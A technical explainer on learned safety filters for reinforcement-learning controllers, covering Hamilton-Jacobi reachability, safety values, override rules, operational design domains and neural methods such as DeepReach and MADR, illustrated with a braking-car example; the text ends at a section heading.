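# Safety controllers learned offline and applied online with guarantees in reinforcement learning

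## Safe sets, safety filters and the reason for learning them offline

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. At every control step, it checks the controller's proposed action. If the machine could still stay safe after that action, the filter passes it on; otherwise, it substitutes a different one. Engineers have put such filters on drones, cars and legged robots. Reinforcement learning has made them more important, because it produces controllers that perform well on average but have no guarantee of safety in any particular situation. The ideal filter can be computed exactly for simple machines, but not for most. Engineers usually instead train an approximate safety controller beforehand in simulation (offline), then use it in a check that needs little computation while the machine runs (online). It is difficult to establish what this approach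 still guarantees.

### Why a penalty for failure is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position, speed, heading and steering angle. An action u is whatever the controller can set at that moment, and a policy is a rule that turns states into actions. After each action, the system moves to a new state and the learner receives a number called the reward. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) gives the standard objective as the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1.

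Subtracting a large number from the reward whenever the machine crashes is the obvious way to add safety, but it still lets the policy trade crash risk for other rewards. Suppose a car earns one point per second saved, loses 1,000 points for a crash, and can save two seconds by squeezing through a gap with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash. The optimal policy takes the gap because it gains two points and loses one on average. With a penalty of 10,000, it avoids that gap but takes one that saves the same time with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a crash. Discounting further weakens the penalty for distant crashes. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 points incurred 500 steps from now reduces today's return by about 6.6 points.

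In a problem with finitely many states, a large enough penalty makes the exact optimum safe. But nobody knows the required size in advance, and training finds only an approximate optimum. A very large penalty also tends to produce a machine that does not move.

In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) treat safety as a hard requirement, not something to trade against performance. They also note that yes-or-no failure costs give the learner no signal until it fails, which makes learning slow and, without a good simulator, means breaking real hardware. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the objective being a sum over time. Safety depends on the worst moment of a trajectory, which many good moments can outweigh in a sum.

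### From the failure set to the safety value

Safety can instead be defined by a failure set, which contains the states that the system must never enter, such as a collision or a fall. The safety margin g(x) is negative exactly when the state x lies in the failure set. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. A margin gives more information than a yes-or-no label because it distinguishes a near miss from a state far from failure.

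The safe set contains only the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever under every allowed disturbance. It is smaller than the set of states with non-negative margin, because a drone can be well clear of a wall and still be moving too fast to avoid it. Disturbances include outside forces, such as wind, and errors in the model, and the disturbance bound limits how large they may be. The doctoral dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the older robotics term "inevitable collision states" for states that are clear of every obstacle but from which a collision can no longer be avoided.

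The safety value V(x) puts a number on this. It is the smallest margin met from x onward, when the controller does its best and the disturbance its worst:

V(x) = max over policies, min over disturbances, min over times t ≥ 0, of g(x_t)

The state x is recoverable if V(x) is zero or more; otherwise, the disturbance can force a failure. A fallback policy is the controller that takes over to keep the system safe, and the best possible one is the policy that attains the maximum. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes V as the solution of a game between the controller and the disturbance.

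A car heading straight for a wall gives the simplest useful case. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the maximum braking, and suppose the car cannot steer. The margin is d. Under full braking the speed falls to zero in v/a seconds at an average of v/2, so the car covers v²/(2a) before it stops. Nothing the driver can do keeps it farther from the wall than braking at once, and the closest approach is the point where it halts:

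V = d − v²/(2a)

At v = 20 m/s and a = 8 m/s², the car needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop. At d = 30 m, V = 5 m, so the car can stop 5 m before the wall. At d = 24 m, the margin is still 24 m, but V = −1 m and the car cannot avoid a collision. Derajić works through the same example with different symbols and notes that V is smaller than the margin by exactly the braking distance. For a car moving away from the wall, V equals the margin.

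Finding some region in which a machine can stay safe is easy. A robot at rest among fixed obstacles can remain at rest, so the motionless states form such a region, but a filter built on them would prevent the robot from ever moving. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Researchers are therefore interested in finding the whole safe set, because a filter interferes less when it covers more of that set.

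### The override rule

Given V and the fallback policy, the basic filter needs only one comparison. The task policy, which pursues the goal without accounting for safety, proposes an action. The filter computes the state that this action would lead to under the worst allowed disturbance. If V is at least zero at that state, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback policy's action instead.

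The safety argument is by induction. The system must start inside the safe set, where V ≥ 0, because no filter can guarantee recovery from a state with negative V. In any state in this set, the fallback has, by the definition of V, an action that keeps V at least zero. So at each step either the task action or the fallback keeps the system recoverable, and the system never reaches a state from which failure can be forced. This makes the safe set forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves. The fallback may never act, but it must remain available.

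Suppose the car is again 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with a task policy that always coasts and a filter that runs ten times a second. At this speed, each coasting step reduces V by 2 m. The filter allows the first two steps, which leave V = 1 m at a distance of 26 m. A third would give V = −1 m, so the filter brakes. Full braking leaves V unchanged because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. After thirteen braking steps the car has slowed to 9.6 m/s, and a coasting step would reduce V by only 0.96 m. The filter allows it, leaving V = 0.04 m, and then brakes the car to a halt 4 cm from the wall.

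This is the least restrictive behaviour that is still safe, but it looks alarming. Hsu and colleagues warn that a task policy that keeps pushing at the boundary can cause chattering and erratic motion as the override switches on and off. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety function may fall, give a smoother correction. Real filters also keep a margin for numerical error and delay, usually by overriding at a threshold slightly above zero. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that besides correct mathematics, a filter needs to meet the control deadline, use fresh state estimates and have a feasible alternative available. In the example, a state estimate one tenth of a second old misplaces the car by up to two metres, more than the slack left when the filter first braked.

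The scheme is attractive for reinforcement learning because it separates safety from the task. Hsu and colleagues show, assuming the exact V, that the filter needs no knowledge of the task and that the task policy can ignore safety and still reach the best performance any safe policy could achieve. Under the same assumption, one filter serves every task the machine is given.

### Why exact computation stops at five or six dimensions

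The car has a formula because it has two state variables and one sensible manoeuvre. For general equations of motion, the standard method lays a grid over the state space and stores one value per grid point, starting with the margin at that point. It then works backward in time. Each pass computes the best value the controller can guarantee one step later against the worst disturbance, and stores either that value or the margin, whichever is smaller. The passes continue until the values stop changing. The error shrinks towards zero as the grid gets finer, so researchers use grid solutions as the reference for other methods.

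The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With N points along each axis and n variables, the grid has N^n points. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) solved a model of a small robot car with five variables (two for position, then speed, heading and steering angle). The grid held about 91 million values and took up 0.7 GB, yet it was fairly coarse, with only about 39 points per axis. At the same resolution, a sixth variable would bring the count to about 3.5 billion. A rigid body in free flight, such as a drone, has twelve variables and would need about 10^19 values, or roughly a hundred million terabytes. Halving the grid spacing in five dimensions multiplies the work by 32.

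Published limits match this arithmetic. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions, and Derajić puts it at roughly five or six. Faster computers have not raised this limit much. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that the grid computation for its six-variable vehicle model and surroundings took over 115 hours and 2.4 GB, even on a coarsened grid. Each solution also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers a new obstacle would, strictly, have to repeat the computation.

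A neural network avoids the table by representing V as a smooth function with a fixed number of parameters, which need not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The networks that Hsu and colleagues trained for the same five-variable car had 69,634 parameters and took up 284 KB, less than a thousandth of the grid's size. Training is slow and needs a great many simulated failures, but these are harmless and there is no deadline. Evaluating a trained network is quick enough for every control step, so the heavy learning is done offline and only a light check runs online. However, the network's V is not the true V, so the induction that proved the car safe no longer holds.

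### From grid-based to learned filters

The theory is much older than the networks. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, studied pursuit and evasion and saw that the question of whether the pursuer catches the evader could be turned into a game over the closest distance between them. A strategy that is optimal for that distance is also optimal for capture. The margin and the safety value come from this idea. Level-set methods later made it possible to compute the safety value on grids.

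Researchers combined filters of this kind with machine learning well before anyone learned the filter itself. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues proposed a reachability-based framework that could work alongside an arbitrary learning algorithm. The task policy was learned, but the safety analysis was still classical. In Ganai and colleagues' table of published results, the early work on safe learning with reachability covers systems with two to six state dimensions.

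*Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) made the link to reinforcement learning. It replaced the usual equation for a sum of rewards with one for the smallest margin, called the safety Bellman equation. It also added a discount because, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the undiscounted version lacks the contraction property that makes repeated updates converge. Standard learning algorithms could then approximate V from simulated experience, which the 2019 paper demonstrated on systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

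Besides relying on approximation, the 2019 method behind that jump assumed a system without disturbances. *ISAACS* restored the adversary by training a disturbance policy against the safety controller, and deliberately tested the method on a five-variable car, where a grid solution could still expose the errors. Other entries in the survey's table reach 76 and 112 dimensions, but those states consist largely of lidar readings, and no grid solution exists at that size for comparison. The definition has hardly changed since. *CrossSafe* (2026), which aims to make filters transferable between robot bodies, still starts from the best achievable smallest margin, again for dynamics without a disturbance term.

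### Three things called a guarantee

Papers on learned filters use or imply the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. Hsu and colleagues' experiments with the robot car illustrate two of them. They started the car from 395 states from which the unfiltered task policy would fail, and applied the worst-case disturbance from the grid solution. A filter that used the sign of the learned V kept the car safe in 94% of runs. When they raised the threshold from zero to 0.05, no runs failed. A different filter, which simulated the fallback policy 50 steps ahead under every allowed disturbance before passing an action, also had no failures and overrode the task policy about as often.

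The two filters with perfect results are nearly indistinguishable on those results alone. The evidence for the one with the raised threshold is that it had no failures in tests, using a threshold tuned by hand on the same system. Derajić explains that this evidence does not extend to other states, because a small error near the boundary of the safe set can flip the sign of V, and a low error at the sampled states proves nothing about the states between them.

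A statistical bound goes further, stating at a chosen confidence level that the probability of failure is below some number when situations come from a specified distribution. Its validity depends on how the test situations were sampled. If the 395 starts had been independent draws from the conditions of use, zero failures would have excluded failure rates above about 0.76% at 95% confidence. But the experimenters picked states from which the learned fallback could hold out against the worst disturbance, so that bound does not apply. Even a valid bound permits failures while every assumption holds, and it no longer applies when deployment differs from the sampled distribution. Hsu and colleagues find such bounds reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worrying for a car on the road, where a probabilistic assessment can miss rare, dangerous events.

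The filter with the 50-step simulation is proven to keep the car out of the failure set for at least 51 steps from any state that passes its check, under any sequence of disturbances within the bound. Each new successful check renews this guarantee. Extending it to all time also requires showing that the car reaches a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. The proof doesn't depend on sampling or on the quality of the learned controller. A poor controller makes the check fail more often but cannot make it pass when the guarantee doesn't hold.

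Such a proof holds only for the states, dynamics and disturbances in its model. Hsu and colleagues defend guarantees in these terms, as conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures. The formula for the braking car is exact, and at 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall it gives a margin of 5 m. But if the road is wet and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² instead of the modelled 8, the car needs 33.3 m to stop and hits the wall.

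## Writing down the failure to be prevented and the conditions covered

The stopping-distance formula failed on the wet road because it assumed dry-road braking. Engineers write such assumptions down in an operational design domain, a term from the standards for automated road vehicles. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes it as the conditions and assumed behaviour under which people can expect a system to run safely. Training, proof and simulated testing rely on this document, so none of them can correct a mistake in it.

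Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, compare the domain to a social contract between a robot's operator and the public. Theirs names a failure set, a disturbance bound D and a deployment set X₀ of allowed starting states. The requirement is then:

for every start x₀ in X₀, every time t ≥ 0 and every sequence of disturbances in D, x_t is outside the failure set

The list should also include the actuator limits, because they determine what the controller can do about a disturbance. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) add the equations of motion and the perception system. For the four-legged robots in *Gameplay Filters*, failure means that any part other than a foot touches the ground. The robot starts in a low stance on flat ground, and a force of up to 50 N may push its torso. The domain excludes slopes and obstacles.

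Regulators take the same approach. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems, which counts as adopted unless countries object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers operational design domains and performance in normal, critical and failure situations. According to UN News (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This requirement is weaker than the formula above, because competent humans sometimes crash in ordinary conditions. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the standard for lifts, which engineers certify for every load up to the limit, not just 95% of them.

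### Choosing the failure set

A margin function turns the list of failures into one number. For a robot among round obstacles, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) uses the smallest distance from the robot to the edge of any obstacle. Different kinds of failure are also combined by taking the smallest value. For the four-legged robots, the margin is the smaller of the lowest torso corner's height minus 10 cm and the lowest knee's height minus 5 cm. With a corner at 25 cm and a knee at 12 cm, the margin is min(15, 7) = 7 cm.

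The filter does not guard against failures that the margin omits. Suppose a truck follows the braking car at the same 20 m/s, 10 m behind, and can brake at only 5 m/s². The car stops in 25 m. The truck needs 40 m to stop but has only 35 m, so it hits the car. The safety value depends only on the wall, so it never goes negative, and the log records a successful override. More simulation will not reveal this failure if the simulator uses the same margin to count failures.

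Designers may leave things out to keep the problem small. Including the truck, for example, adds two state variables, its gap and its speed, which doubles the dimension of the problem. Simplified margins are also common in research. In a simulated moon landing, Hsu and colleagues measured the margin from the lander's centre, so a leg can strike the ground while the margin is still positive.

### Choosing the disturbance bound

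If up to δ m/s² of braking may be lost, the worst case for the car is to lose all of it throughout the stop. Its safety value becomes

V = d − v²/(2(a − δ))

With a = 8 m/s², the same car at the same place gets a different answer for each bound:

| Braking that may be lost (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s (m) | V at 30 m and 20 m/s (m) | Highest safe speed at 30 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 21.9 |
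| 1 | 28.6 | 1.4 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 | −3.3 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 50.0 | −20.0 | 15.5 |
| 8 | never stops | no safe action | 0 |

The state becomes unsafe at a loss of 1.33 m/s². With a bound of 2 m/s², the filter must start braking at 33.3 m, which is needlessly early on a dry road. With a bound of 8 m/s², the safe set contains only the stationary states.

Fisac and colleagues recommend making the bound as tight as possible while still covering the unknown dynamics. If the bound is too large, the machine cannot do its job. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) cites Volvo's City Safety system, whose method does not work at high speed because the set of places the car might reach becomes so large that the system would intervene constantly. During training, an excessive bound is easy to mistake for poor learning, because in both cases the simulated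 adversary wins nearly every run.

When the bound is too small, the machine can crash even though its check has passed. Borquez and Fisac built a filter for a simulated racing car with a friction coefficient of 1.05, then lowered the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter. At the original friction, no filtered car crashed in 60 laps. At the lower friction, a permissive filter, which let the car give up to 55% of its remaining clearance at each step, crashed in 10 of 60 laps. A cautious filter with a limit of 8% had no crashes, but only because its extra clearance happened to be enough; it had no guarantee either. Borquez and Fisac point out that a deployed system generally cannot detect when its assumptions have stopped holding.

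Of the seven methods that learn without equations of motion in Ganai and colleagues' table, five consider no disturbance, which in effect sets the disturbance bound to zero. Even if such a method found the exact safety value, the result would apply only to a machine that behaves exactly like its simulator.

In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of both errors in 50 simulated drone flights, each with ten goals, through a city where the wind strengthened towards street level. A filter that assumed the strongest wind everywhere had no failures, but the drone often never left its starting region above the roofs. A second filter switched between precomputed safety values according to the wind it had just measured, and 96% of its flights failed. Each value was correct only if the wind stayed within the current bound, but the drone kept descending into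 stronger wind.

The paper's own method starts from the measured wind and lets the bound grow with time, at a rate estimated from recent measurements. With safety values computed on a grid, this specification removed most of the failures. Only 2% of flights failed, and the drone came much closer to its goals. With a learned safety value, 34% failed, which the paper attributes largely to errors in the learned function.

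These results bear on a dispute about worst-case analysis. Ganai and colleagues warn that it can lead to excessively conservative solutions. Nguyen and colleagues call this a misconception, because "worst case" refers only to the set the designer specifies, and if a robot guards against events that nobody cares about, the designer should exclude them. This advice is right for the car on a road that is always dry, but it doesn't help the drone, because the strong wind is real and excluding it would make the document false. A more detailed bound, which depended on where the drone was and how long it would take to leave, did help.

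Engineers can also estimate the bound from data, but then the guarantee is no more certain than the estimate. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) therefore calls the result a high-probability guarantee. It adds that each new bound requires recomputing the safe set, which standard methods cannot do during operation for most realistic systems.

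### Allowing for sensor error

The safety value depends on the true state, and most of the theory assumes the controller knows that state. Hsu and colleagues state this assumption for their robot car. Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing for moderate estimation errors by enlarging the failure set and the disturbance bound.

Enlarging the failure set alone can leave too little margin at some speeds and too much at others. Suppose the car's sensors may be off by 1 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. Treating the wall as 1 m closer covers the distance error exactly. The speed error adds 0.6 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s, 1.3 m at 20 m/s and 2.5 m at 40 m/s. A fixed allowance of 2 m for both errors is enough at 10 m/s but too small at 20 m/s. It also prevents the car from parking within 2 m of the wall. An engineer would see failures only at high speed and might well blame the learned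 controller rather than the allowance.

It is better to evaluate V at the worst state consistent with the readings. For a reading of 30 m and 20 m/s, that state is 29 m and 20.5 m/s, which gives V = 2.7 m instead of 5 m. This works for the car because full braking is the best action in every state it might be in. But a robot that cannot tell whether an obstacle is on its left or its right may have no action that is safe in both cases, even though it could recover in either case if it knew which side the obstacle was on.

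### Avoiding failure and reaching safety

The requirement covers all future time, but a simulation covers only a finite horizon. An avoid objective requires only that the system stay out of the failure set, so over a finite horizon it can accept a state from which failure is already unavoidable. For example, suppose a filter checks whether full braking would keep a car from hitting a wall within the next second. At 20 m/s, a braking car travels 16 m in that second, so the check passes at any distance of 16 m or more. If the task policy coasts, the filter starts braking about 16 m from the wall, which is 9 m too late, and the car hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

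A reach-avoid objective asks the system to arrive at a target set without failing on the way. If ℓ(x) is a target margin, non-negative exactly when x is in the target set, the outcome of a run over horizon H is

J = max over times τ ≤ H of min{ ℓ(x_τ), smallest g(x_s) for s ≤ τ }

For each possible arrival time, the inner minimum takes the worse of two numbers: how well the state meets the target, and the closest the run has come to failure so far. The outer maximum picks the best arrival time. J is non-negative only if the system reaches the target with no earlier failure.

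For the car, the target is to be stationary and clear of the wall, where it can keep its brakes on indefinitely. If a one-second check shows that the car can reach this target without a collision, it therefore establishes safety for all time. A short horizon now limits the car's speed. The car can stop within one second only from 8 m/s or less, so the filter holds it to that speed even on an empty road. With a horizon of 2.5 s, it can drive at 20 m/s and start braking 25 m from the wall, exactly as the true safety value requires.

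Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern with a simulated four-legged robot. The reach-avoid filter had no failures at any horizon they tried, down to ten steps, though it intervened more often as the horizon shrank. At short horizons, the avoid-only filter had more failures than the task policy with no filter. Controllers trained with the avoid-only method also flipped the real robot over almost at once.

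The argument for lasting safety depends on the target being controlled-invariant, meaning that some policy can keep the system inside it under every allowed disturbance. Reach-avoid problems in general do not require this. Hsu and colleagues note in their work on reach-avoid learning that a system may reach its target safely from a state outside the safe set. For example, a racing car that crosses the finish line and then hits the barrier has met a reach-avoid objective.

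Designers usually choose the target from knowledge of the machine. Many walking robots come with a controller that holds a default stance, and the drone in the simulated city could retreat to the open air above the roofs. But Nguyen and colleagues chose their robot's stance set empirically, so the claim that it stays safe for all time relies on observed stability rather than a proof. A badly chosen target also shrinks the safe set. An aeroplane can circle safely for hours, but a filter would reject nearly all of its flight if the target were "stationary on the ground" and the horizon were one minute.

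### Scale and smoothness of the margin

Many margins describe the same failure set, because only the sign of the margin determines whether a state is a failure. The car's margin could be d, or tanh(0.1d), which maps every distance into the range from −1 to 1. Exact computation gives the same safe set for both, since an increasing function that keeps zero at zero does not change which moment of a run is the worst. However, an override threshold tuned for one margin cannot be reused for the other, because a threshold of 0.05 means 5 cm with the first and 50 cm with the second.

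A learned value is more sensitive to the choice. Training usually minimises a squared error, so large values far from any obstacle can outweigh the small ones near the boundary, where the sign changes. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the tanh form with the same factor of 0.1 to make training smoother. Mixed units cause a related problem. The target margin for the four-legged robots combines heights, speeds and rotation rates. If heights were in metres and rotation rates in degrees per second, turning 5°/s too fast would count as −5, while a torso 5 cm too high would count as only −0.05.

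The opposite extreme is a yes-or-no margin, 1 outside the failure set and −1 inside. Hsu and colleagues compared their reach-avoid objective with a conventional sum of rewards and penalties, on a particle that had to steer past two thin obstacles. The conventional learner failed to avoid the obstacles in the central region. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value may have changed so abruptly at the obstacles that the reward for reaching the target could not spread to the states below. The comparison changed the objective as well as the margin, so it does not isolate the effect of smoothness.

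*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function (2025)* gives more direct evidence from a case where a network infers the margin from images. Without a penalty on steep gradients, lowering the parameter that limits how fast the safety function may fall barely changed the filter's behavior. Adding the penalty made it possible to use that parameter to make the filter gentler or more aggressive.

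Distances are much smoother than yes-or-no labels because they are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their slope has a fixed limit. Moving the robot by 1 m changes its distance to an obstacle by at most 1 m. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reports that a value function with this property appears to speed up learning. But taking the smallest of several distances leaves a kink wherever the nearest obstacle changes, and some networks fit kinks badly. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), the margin for a drone flying near a gate combined the distance to the gate with limits on speed. A network built from sine waves, a common choice when training needs accurate slopes, produced ripples across the learned safety value and missed the value's true shape near the gate.

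## Training a safety value function from known equations of motion

The margin and the disturbance bound together determine the safety value. An engineer who knows the equations of motion, ẋ = f(x, u, w), which give the rate of change of the state x under action u and disturbance w, can write down an equation that the safety value must satisfy at every state. Grid solvers work through this equation point by point. A neural network can instead learn to satisfy it, using no real or simulated crashes and no examples of correct safety values.

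### The equation that the safety value satisfies

Let V(x, τ) be the safety value over a horizon of τ seconds. With no time left, only the present margin counts, so V(x, 0) = g(x). For longer horizons, V satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ H − ∂V/∂τ, g(x) − V(x, τ) } = 0

H = max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

The gradient ∇V contains the slope of V in each state variable. Multiplying each slope by the corresponding rate in f and adding the products gives the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The Hamiltonian H is that rate when the controller acts to raise V as much as possible and the disturbance acts to lower it as much as possible. The term −∂V/∂τ accounts for the decrease in remaining time. The first entry, r = H − ∂V/∂τ, is therefore the total rate at which V changes along the motion. The second entry is the gap between the present margin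 and the worst margin still to come.

The smaller entry is set to zero at every state, so r is never negative and V never exceeds the margin g. If the worst moment lies ahead, V is below g and r is zero, because a correct forecast doesn't change while both sides play as forecast. If the worst moment is now, V equals g, and r can be positive because the system may be moving away from danger.

The braking car makes this easy to check. Its distance d to the wall shrinks at rate v, and its speed v falls at the braking rate u, which lies between 0 and a. The formula V = d − v²/(2a) has slope 1 in distance and −v/a in speed, so

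H = max over u of (−v + vu/a)

Full braking, u = a, gives the largest value, which is zero. If the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, V does not depend on τ, so r = 0. The second entry is the braking distance v²/(2a), which is positive, so the smaller of the two is zero, as required. If the horizon is too short for the car to stop, V = d − vτ + aτ²/2, and H and ∂V/∂τ both equal aτ − v, so r is also zero. With d = 30 m, v = 20 m/s and a = 8 m/s², V falls from 30 m at τ = 0 to 14 m at τ = 1 s and 5 m at τ = 2.5 s, when the car has stopped.

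Checking a formula against the equation can also reveal that it is wrong, even when the right formula is unknown. Suppose an engineer assumes a braking deceleration of 10 m/s² and writes W = d − v²/20. If the real deceleration is 8 m/s², W changes at a rate of −0.2v even under full braking, so it falls at 4 m/s when the speed is 20 m/s. Over the 25 m stop, W loses 5 m, the amount by which it overstated the safety value at the start.

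### How DeepReach trains on the equation

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) turns this check into a training signal. Its network takes a state and a time and outputs V. Each training step uses about 65,000 randomly drawn states and times. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to compute a neural network's weight updates, gives the exact slopes of V with respect to every input. These slopes are used to calculate H and then r, and the loss at each point is the size of the residual, |min{r, g − V}|. A second loss term, with weight λ, penalises any difference between V and g at τ = 0. Without this term, the network could satisfy the inequality everywhere by outputting a constant below every possible margin, which would mark every state as unsafe.

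Finding H requires the best action and the worst disturbance at every sampled point. In most mechanical systems, both enter the equations of motion linearly, so the optimal value of each is at a limit of its range, such as full braking, and the sign of H's slope with respect to that input determines which limit. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends the method to systems where finding H requires numerical optimisation.

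The value function's slopes are used in the training loss and later to choose the fallback action. The common ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slopes are constant within each piece and jump between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin used sine activations instead. On their main benchmark, networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations had errors about ten times larger. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* avoids using slopes by working in discrete time steps and evaluating the learned value function directly to find good actions.

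Training starts at τ = 0, where the correct value of V is known, and gradually extends the horizon. V at two seconds depends on V at one second, so a network trained on all horizons at once would fit its values at longer horizons to incorrect values at shorter ones.

The main benchmark, Air3D, has three state variables, which describe the relative position and heading of two vehicles. One vehicle tries to cause a collision and the other tries to avoid it. After 16 hours of training on one GPU, the learned set of unsafe states differed from the true one by 0.43% in volume. Bansal and Tomlin then described the same game with six variables, three for each vehicle. Training took 17 hours and the error hardly changed. They concluded that the computation needed depends on how complicated the value function is, not directly on the number of variables.

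Engineers usually approximate a game with two evaders and one pursuer by solving it for each pair of vehicles and combining the unsafe sets. The full nine-variable solution contained unsafe states that this approximation missed, from which the pursuer could force the two evaders to collide with each other. But Bansal and Tomlin were cautious about guarantees, because a learned function will inevitably contain errors.

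### Building in the boundary condition

A low loss at a state doesn't mean that V is accurate there. Suppose a network adds 3 m to the braking car's true value everywhere. The slopes stay the same, so r is still zero. For horizons long enough to stop, the second entry also stays positive at any speed above 6.9 m/s, so the loss is zero at all those states. The loss is nonzero only at low speeds and short horizons, where V now exceeds the margin. An error there carries over to every longer horizon, so the condition at τ = 0 needs special care.

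DeepReach treats that condition as one loss term among two, and the result depends on the weight λ. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the choice by writing the value as

V(x, τ) = g(x) + τ · N(x, τ)

where N is the network's output. At τ = 0 the second term vanishes, so V equals g whatever the network does. They compared methods by "recovered volume", the share of the state space that remains in the learned safe set after the override threshold has risen far enough to meet a target failure rate. At a 99.99% safety level, the change raised the recovered volume from 41% to 61% for a wheeled robot among obstacles, and from 0.4% to 33% for a rocket landing. A version that learned the difference from g without forcing it to zero at τ = 0 reached only 12% on the rocket, so most of the gain there came from meeting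 the condition exactly.

### Guiding the network with simulated trajectories

Even with the boundary built in, the residual can be too weak a signal. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) found that plain DeepReach failed even on a very simple system, a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The safe set it produced was far too optimistic, with a recovered volume of zero.

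To fix this, they borrow from model predictive control, which plans by simulating many candidate action sequences and choosing the best. From a random state, the computer simulates 100 sequences, keeps the one with the largest worst-case margin, and samples again around it, for ten rounds in total. The final sequence's worst-case margin becomes a label for V at that state. No sequence that the machine can carry out has a margin above the true V, so the labels may underestimate V but can't overestimate it, except through time-step errors. The network trains on the labels and the residual together. Each time the training horizon grows by 0.2 seconds, the computer generates new labels, using the learned V to account for the future beyond the end of the simulation. A final phase penalises false-safe errors 100 times more heavily.

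For the drone, 300 starting states, simulated in about a second, were enough to recover 24.6% of the state space, compared with a true safe volume of 26.2%. A network trained only on labels, without the residual, recovered nothing even with ten million labels, because its output was too noisy near the boundary.

The same training raised the recovered volume from 71% to 94% for a quadrotor with 13 variables, and from zero to 76% for a model racing car with seven. Without the growing horizon, the recovered volume fell to zero in both systems. In 30 simulated runs, an imitation-learned driver crashed the racing car every time, after 36 m on average. With the learned filter, the same driver never crashed and covered 187 m on average before time ran out.

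In the largest test, which had 40 variables, the task was to reach a target rather than avoid failure. The method recovered 97% of the true set, compared with 38% for plain DeepReach. One variable drives the other 39, which do not affect one another, so the problem splits into small pieces, and this makes the correct answer available for comparison. The result shows that the network can handle 40 inputs, but not that it can handle 40 variables that all interact. The seven-variable racing car took longer to train than either the quadrotor or the 40-variable system.

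Feng and colleagues left out disturbances, but *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) includes an adversary that chooses them. This makes labelling harder because both the control and the disturbance must be chosen well. *MADR* generates two sets of labels. For one, it searches for the best control while the disturbance follows the slopes of the current learned V. For the other, it searches for the worst disturbance while the control follows those slopes. With a perfect search, the first set would never fall below the true value and the second would never rise above it, but a search over a limited number of samples doesn't guarantee this.

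MADR came close to the grid solution in a six-variable pursuit game. In games started from 100 barely safe states, the grid solution's pursuer caught the grid solution's evader 10% of the time, MADR's 17%, ISAACS's 60% and plain DeepReach's 71%. For a 13-variable quadrotor in simulated wind, MADR kept 98.9% of 100,000 runs safe, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS. Teoh and colleagues also flew a 20-variable pursuit game between two real drones. They leave error bounds and formal guarantees to future work.

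Labels may not always be necessary. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train on the residual alone but sample it along simulated trajectories that follow the current learned V with some added noise. On the 40-variable system, the relative error in V was 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the method of Feng and colleagues. On the racing car, however, Park and Tu's controller kept only 72% of starting states safe, compared with 82% for the earlier method. They suspect that small simulation errors grew quickly in that model and moved the samples to the wrong parts of the state space. Training with labels is less sensitive to such errors because it still samples the residual evenly across the state space.

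### Why the sign of the error matters

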